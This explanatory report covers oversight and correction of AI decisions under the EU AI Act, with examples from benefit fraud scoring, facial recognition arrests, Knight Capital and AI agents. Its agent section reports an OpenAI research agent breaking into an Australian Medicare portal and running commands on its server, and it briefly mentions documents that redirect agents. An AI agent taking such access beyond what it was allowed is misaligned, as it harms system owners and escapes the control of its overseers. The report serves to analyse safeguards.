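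Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They had models classify a statement and its opposite separately as true or false, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. If two models accept both statements, they share at least one error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. A checker can catch those only if it has information the first model lacked. A simple program that looks up a claimant's payslips may therefore be more useful to a benefit agency than a second powerful model that reads the same file.

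### Logs, audits and post-market monitoring

Checks on single outputs cannot show that a system is getting worse, because the decline is visible only across many cases. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs, which make it possible to look for such a decline. For the fraud model, a useful entry would contain the input data, the model version, the score, the caseworker's decision and what later turned out to be true. Buscemi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, in which any later change leaves a trace.

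Some declines in a model's reliability can be detected before anyone knows which outputs were correct. In the earlier example of a fraud model that screens a million people, a new reporting rule doubled the number of honest people flagged. This raised total flags from 59,000 to 108,500, a change an agency would notice if it counted flags every week. But if fraud falls by half and the error rates stay the same, the total drops only from 59,000 to 54,500, even though a much smaller share of the flags are correct. To detect this, the agency has to record whether its investigations find fraud.

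Investigating flags reveals false positives but not the cases that the model missed, so the agency also needs to audit unflagged cases at random. Of the 8,000 automated decisions in the abstention example, 200 were wrong. If an auditor reassesses 400 of the 8,000 at random, they should find about ten errors, which would put the true error rate between about 1.3% and 4.5%. That is precise enough to detect a rise to 10%, but not to 3%. The auditor should not see the model's output before reaching a judgement. Gaube and colleagues suggest similar roles for a hospital, with a senior radiologist auditing diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watching for drift.

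Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for post-market monitoring, and to collect and analyse data from deployers or other sources on the system's performance throughout its life. A provider can see patterns that no single customer can. If 50 agencies each find two strange errors in a month, each may dismiss them as bad luck, but the provider has 100 errors to compare.

### Why appeals understate errors

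An agency that relied on complaints instead of the audits could miss most of its errors. Suppose the 200 errors among the automated decisions consist of 120 people who wrongly lost a benefit and 80 who wrongly received one. The 80 have no reason to appeal. If 30% of the 120 appeal and three quarters of those appeals succeed, the agency counts 27 errors and estimates its error rate at 0.3%, when the true rate is 2.5%.

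The people who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone affected. Someone who is ill, does not speak the language or never received the letter is less likely to object, so the worst errors may not show up in appeals.

Appeals are still a useful warning, as the MiDAS cases in Michigan showed. If only a few people appeal but a high proportion of them succeed, an agency should audit the cases of people who did not appeal.

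### Confident errors, unknown answers and uneven abstention

The model had fairly high confidence in the 200 errors that remain after abstention. The agency could defer more cases, but with diminishing returns. If the next 2,000 cases contained 80 errors, caseworkers would do twice as much work to find about a quarter more errors. Confidence scores cannot flag a mistake that the model makes with complete certainty, such as one based on a false pattern learned from biased records, so detecting it requires evidence from outside the model.

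Some decisions also have no right answer to check against at the time. Sargeant and colleagues give the examples of credit and reoffending, where the model predicts something that has not happened yet and may never happen. A loan officer who takes over an uncertain case cannot know the outcome either. If the bank refuses the loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so it can check its model's calibration only on people it accepted. It could lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, but a court could not reasonably release high-risk defendants at random to test a model.

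A system can also abstain more often for some groups than for others. According to *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), it abstains equally often for every group at every possible cut-off only if its confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. Such independence is unlikely if the training data contain fewer examples of one group. A system that abstains on 20% of cases overall could be abstaining on 18% in a group of 9,000 people and 38% in a group of 1,000.

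Sargeant and colleagues argue that such a cut-off could amount to unlawful discrimination under British law, because people in the second group wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. They prefer to show the officer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, and think this would be easier to justify legally. They acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether the warnings improve decisions.

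How serious the imbalance is depends on what happens to people whose cases are deferred compared with everyone else. A loan applicant whose case is deferred may wait a week for money that others get in a minute. For a benefit claimant, deferral means a caseworker reviews the file before the payment stops, so frequent deferral may protect the smaller group. To find out, an agency would have to compare the groups' waiting times and final error rates, as well as how often the system defers their cases.

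## Approving, stopping and reversing actions

A check can be very good at finding errors and still come too late to help. If a caseworker finds a wrong fraud flag before the claimant's payment stops, the claimant loses nothing, but if the payment stopped a week ago, the claimant may already owe rent.

### Prevention, interruption, reversal and compensation

Suppose the fraud model wrongly flags a claimant, and the housing benefit agency plans to reclaim €1,200 through 12 monthly deductions. The agency can prevent the wrong action by reading the claimant's answer before the first deduction. It can interrupt the action by stopping after the third deduction, and undo part of it by repaying the €300 already taken. It can also compensate the claimant for losses it cannot undo, such as a flat the claimant had to leave.

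Later remedies usually leave more damage behind, but prevention takes time and also holds up correct actions. The right choice depends on how severe the harm from a wrong action would be, how much of it someone could reverse, and how long the action can wait. A reasonable rule is:

- If a wrong action could do severe and irreversible harm and there is time to check, a person should approve it first.
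- If there is no time, the software should enforce limits that people set and tested in advance, and someone should be able to interrupt it.
- If the harm would be minor and easy to reverse, the system can act immediately, as long as the affected person finds out and can quickly get a mistake corrected.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Time to check | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit cut | The agency can repay money but rarely restore a lost home | Days or weeks | The claimant's answer and a caseworker's approval before the cut |
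| Arrest | Nobody can give back time in custody | Minutes to months | Independent evidence before the arrest |
| Drug dose | Anything from none to death | Minutes, or none for an automatic pump | Approval of dangerous doses, and a fixed maximum for all |
| Emergency braking | A car behind may crash into the vehicle | About a second | Automatic braking, tested in advance |

At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a pedestrian 20 metres ahead would hit the pedestrian before touching the brake, so an automatic braking system that waited for the driver's approval would brake too late.

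Drug doses vary too much for a single safeguard. A hospital can have two nurses confirm a dose of chemotherapy, but someone wearing an insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes has to rely on a maximum dose and an alarm. Arrests also differ in urgency. Police may have minutes to stop an armed suspect, but they have plenty of time to check who cashed a stolen cheque last winter.

### Two people for a biometric match

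Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification separately before the deployer acts on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether travellers match their own passports. Under Recital 73, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and an automatic log entry for each confirmation can be enough.

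The word "separately" is important because a second check, like a second AI model, adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Even officers who never confer may make the same mistake, because the software chose the face for its resemblance to the suspect. A second check is therefore more useful if it relies on something other than the face, such as where the person was at the time of the crime.

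The possible exemption for police, migration, border and asylum authorities could remove much of this protection, because they are among the main users of such systems. But the Act separately forbids police to rely solely on a biometric match when making a decision with adverse legal effects.

Private companies are not exempt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted customers between 2012 and 2020 because its system had wrongly matched them with suspected shoplifters. One of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. In the EU, two people would have to confirm each match before a shop could act on it, if data protection law allowed the shop to use such cameras at all.

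### Error rates in facial recognition

In 2019 the American standards institute NIST found that false positive rates in face recognition often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than three. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend heavily on photo quality, such as when a camera underexposes dark skin. False positives occur even with excellent photos, mainly because some people look alike. Having too few training images from one group can also make false positives more common in that group.

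Algorithms have improved greatly since then. Slides by Grother, a NIST researcher, show broad gains in accuracy between 2017 and 2026 and list the use of old algorithms as a risk. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups. An organisation that bought its software years ago may not have benefited from these improvements.

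British police are an example. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software that forces then used to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photos. The relevant measure is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives these results:

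| Group | False positive identification rate | Wrong results per 1,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian people | 4% | 40 |
| Black people | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 4 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 |

The AI Incident Database notes that these rates apply when the match threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match, is set lower. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, says it has since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement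 on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the problem earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. Even if software wrongly matches two different people in only 3 of every 100,000 comparisons, a search through 19 million photos would return about 570 wrong faces. Police searches therefore need a much stricter match threshold than unlocking a phone does, and the wrong faces that still get through will tend to look very much like the suspect.

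### Wrongful arrests and the checks police skipped

A false facial recognition match only puts someone on a list of candidates, so the harm depends on what police do next. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) count 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States since 2019, mostly of Black people. The ACLU has represented several of the victims.

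One of them, Kimberlee Williams, lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, where someone had impersonated bank customers and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the thief to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name. Police in one county learned that the match came from software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that the thief had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's case.

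The detectives compared the photos and thought the two women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. They also did not investigate a name on one of the fraudulent cheques. Williams spent six months in jail. Several officers had looked at the match, but they all relied on the same resemblance, and two of the counties already knew that another force suspected her.

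The other cases show similar omissions:

| Skipped check | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the person fits the description | Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Whether the person could have been there | Robert Dillon lived about five hours away from the scene |
| Physical evidence | Police arrested Nijeer Parks before they had the DNA and fingerprint results |
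| An untainted identification | At least seven arrests followed a photo line-up built around the software's match |

A line-up held after a facial recognition match is often not independent evidence. The software finds the face most similar to the suspect's, and police put it next to faces that are less similar. A witness who picks the closest resemblance is then picking the face the software found.

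In Dillon's case, police had plenty of time. An investigator first phoned him in December 2023, eight months before the arrest, according to *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit*. The ACLU of Florida says police had searched number plate records and found no trace of his car near the scene, but left this out of their application for an arrest warrant.

The 14 known cases include only those in which the software's role came to light, and Maryland police concealed it from the court that issued the warrant for Williams. They are few compared with the number of searches, about 25,000 a month in Britain alone, which is a fair reason not to dismiss a tool that also helps to catch criminals. But the missing checks would have taken little time compared with six months in jail.

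A federal court in Kentucky took a similar view in November 2026. A detective had allegedly relied only on facial recognition to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is not among the 14, as a cheque fraud suspect. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled police may not arrest someone based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not decide whether the detective, who denies wrongdoing, is liable. According to the complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. Written policies alone evidently do not ensure that officers look for other evidence.

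A rule that blocks the next step is a stronger safeguard. Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up, and Indiana has enacted a similar rule. This restriction addresses the risk that a second officer or a witness will wrongly confirm the match.

### Automatic limits and Knight Capital

People cannot approve each action when software takes thousands a minute. The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through actions its software took too fast for people to approve. The software did not use AI, but an AI system that acts as fast could fail in the same way.

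The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, which the new type of order accidentally reactivated. While processing 212 customer orders, that server sent millions of orders to the stock market. In about 45 minutes, Knight unintentionally traded 397 million shares.

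Before the market opened, Knight Capital's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the company had not set them up as alerts, and staff did not act on them. When the losses began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the same error on those servers.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it. The account ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed the limit after about one second. An enforced limit could have kept the loss small without anyone having to understand the fault.

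The SEC had already adopted a rule for this danger in 2010. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if their price or size looks wrong. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, its first penalty under the rule.

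A benefit agency could use the same idea. If its model normally suspends 20 payments in a morning, the payment system could refuse to suspend more than 40 until a supervisor has investigated. If the model flagged 300 payments for suspension one morning, 260 claimants would keep their money during the investigation. This limit would contain sudden failures, but a model that wrongly suspends 20 payments every morning would never reach it, so the agency would still need a caseworker to approve each suspension.

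### When stopping is unsafe

Article 14(4)(e) covers the ability to intervene in a system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must halt "in a safe state", because an abrupt stop can cause harm.

For each stage of use, the provider has to determine which state is safe when the system is stopped and test whether the system reaches it. A driverless car that stops on a level crossing is in greater danger than one that keeps moving, so its stop function has to bring it to a safe place first. A surgical robot may need to hold an instrument still until a surgeon can withdraw it. A ventilator should switch to a simple backup mode and sound an alarm, since a patient who depends on it could die if it turned off.

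Stopping office software partway through a task can also cause problems. If someone stops a bank transfer after the money has left one account but before it reaches the other, the money is missing from both. Databases avoid this with transactions, which either complete all the steps or cancel all of them. Sometimes a system that is told to stop should finish the work it has started and refuse new work.

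An agency also has to decide how much to stop. Switching off the payment system cuts off rent money for all 10,000 claimants, while switching off only the fraud model leaves caseworkers with fewer leads. Knight's staff could have limited the damage by disconnecting the faulty software from the market, but they lacked clear instructions on when to do so. An overseer who has to phone three managers for permission may act too late, even with a working stop button.

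### AI agents that act in many steps

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as email, databases or a web browser. A benefits agent might read a claimant's file, look up a payslip, recalculate the benefit, send a letter and change the payment. Small error rates add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will make at least one mistake in about 40% of 50-step runs.

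The AI Act was written before such agents were common. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk, and that the Act's oversight rules poorly suit systems meant to work largely without people. The benefits agent would be high-risk because of its use, so the agency would still have to decide where in the series a person should step in.

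Approving every step would take so long that the agent would be of little use. Reading a file or drafting a letter harms nobody directly, so the agent could do both alone. A sent letter is harder to take back, and cutting the payment can do lasting damage, so a caseworker should approve the cut. The approval screen should describe the effect in plain terms, such as "stop €800 monthly rent payment from 1 March", rather than just name a software function.

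A reviewer who judges each step separately can miss a danger that comes from the combination. Suppose the agent records a wrong new address for a claimant, sends its questions there, gets no reply and then closes the claim. Each early step looks routine and reversible, but together they deny the claimant a chance to be heard. The caseworker who approves the closure therefore needs to see the steps that led to it.

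Limited permissions work even when nobody is monitoring the agent. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish what data an agent may access, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what actions it may take. Traditional access control covers only data access. An agent that can read payment records but cannot change them cannot stop someone's rent payment, even if it misunderstands its task or a malicious document redirects it. Fixed limits can also help with ordinary bad judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial in which an agent running an office vending machine repeatedly sold goods below cost. A minimum price in the till software would have prevented those sales.

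Evidence from programmers suggests that people approve most of what agents ask for. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. In a separate analysis, it found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving each action to monitoring the agent.

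Most requests may have been harmless, so a 93% approval rate does not prove carelessness. But someone who approves dozens of harmless requests a day may also approve a dangerous one. An organisation can reduce this risk by asking for approval only for serious actions. Replacing approval with monitoring makes more sense for code that a programmer can restore from a backup than for a benefit cut, which may affect the claimant before a supervisor notices it.

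### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to make the server carry out the agent's instructions.

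Documents later tabled in parliament give the following timeline, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the responsible agency, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
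| 11 September | Agency staff see the email about 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he dated the breach to 18 July, but AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026), published in Gulf News, also places it in June.

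The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, and the deputy prime minister described the data as "not particularly sensitive". But this was partly luck. If the agent had copied patient records, nobody could have made them private again. OpenAI did not notice the breach for weeks, so nobody could interrupt the agent. Preventing the breach would have required technical limits, such as letting the agent contact only approved websites or blocking attempts to run commands on someone else's server.

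Faster notification would have let the agency fix the weakness sooner, though it would not have prevented the breach. For 83 days after the agent got in, someone else could have used the same weakness. OpenAI has since introduced a framework for disclosing such incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that, while the framework was being prepared, some safety researchers criticised it for being voluntary.

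### Who has to start a correction

When a wrong action has already taken effect, the law provides several ways to correct it, but different people have to start them.

| Remedy | Who must start it | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 26) | The deployer | The person learns that a high-risk system played a part in a decision |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The affected person, who asks the deployer | The person learns the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
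| Appeal | The affected person | An authority or court changes the decision |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | The provider | The provider repairs, disables, withdraws or recalls the system |
| Incident report (Article 73) | The provider, often after a warning from the deployer | An authority can investigate and protect others |
| Product liability claim | The injured person | The manufacturer pays compensation |

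Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A claimant could use this right to learn that changes in working hours raised the fraud score, and then send in the employer's letter. The Act does not create a right to appeal the decision, so the claimant has to rely on national administrative law or, for fully automated decisions, the GDPR.

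Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must correct the problem immediately and inform its customers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities. When one claimant's appeal reveals a fault in the fraud model, correcting it protects every future claimant. But the correction does not pay back people the fault has already harmed, so the agency should also reopen their cases without waiting for them to appeal.

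Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities.

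The article would probably not have covered the Medicare breach, because a general research agent is not a high-risk system. A 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it sent its email. The Act has a separate reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make it easier for some victims to get compensation. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also ease the burden of proof if the technology is too complex for the victim to explain what went wrong.

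The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Someone injured by a driverless car could therefore claim against its manufacturer. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as rent money lost by an honest claimant, or discrimination alone. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. Victims of these harms depend on national law, under which they may have to prove that the agency or the software company was at fault.

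Even a successful claim can leave much of the harm unrepaired. Randal Quran Reid, another of the 14 people wrongly arrested after a face match, received a $200,000 settlement, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error leads to 200k settlement*. Christopher Gatlin, also on the list, spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name. Compensation cannot restore that time, so police cannot treat it as a substitute for checking a match before an arrest.

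### The cost of waiting

Every check before an action also delays the correct actions. Suppose the housing benefit agency gets 585 flagged files a month but has staff to review only 500 properly. The backlog grows by 85 files a month and reaches 1,020 after a year, which is about two months of work.

If the agency keeps paying during this delay, it loses money to the fraudsters in the queue, but if it suspends payments, honest claimants go without rent money for two months. The agency can usually bear the loss more easily, so payments should normally continue during a review.

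A rough comparison can show whether a check is worth its delay. Let *e* be the share of proposed actions that are wrong and *c* the share of those that the check catches. *H* is the irreversible harm of a wrong action, *D* is the harm from delaying a correct one, and *K* is the cost of the check. Leaving aside correct actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, the check does more good than harm if

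*e* × *c* × *H* > *K* + (1 − *e*) × *D*

In the housing benefit example, 495 of 585 flags are wrong, so *e* is about 0.85. Suppose caseworkers catch 90% of these, a wrongful suspension causes €1,000 of irreversible harm, a review costs €40, and delaying a justified suspension costs €400. For each flag, the check then prevents about €760 of harm and costs about €100.

The result reverses for a family that applies for benefit for the first time. Suppose the model's recommendations to approve are wrong in 2% of cases, and each wrongful payment costs the agency €500 it cannot recover. Suppose also that a three-week review leaves an eligible family €200 worse off through debts and missed meals. Reviewing each application before payment would save about €9 and cost about €236, so the agency should pay immediately and check a sample later. It should therefore be slower to take a benefit away than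 to grant one, even if the same model makes both recommendations.

The result, like that of the expected-harm formula, cannot override a claimant's right to a hearing. The people who wait rarely get to decide how much a missed meal or a night in custody should count.

Organisations can often act both quickly and safely by splitting an action into parts. If software finds signs of a stroke on a brain scan, it can alert a specialist team at once, because the team can stand down if the alarm is false. While the team prepares, a doctor can confirm the diagnosis before anyone gives a drug that could cause bleeding in the brain. Similarly, police can respond to a face match by checking where the person was on the day of the crime before they apply for a warrant.
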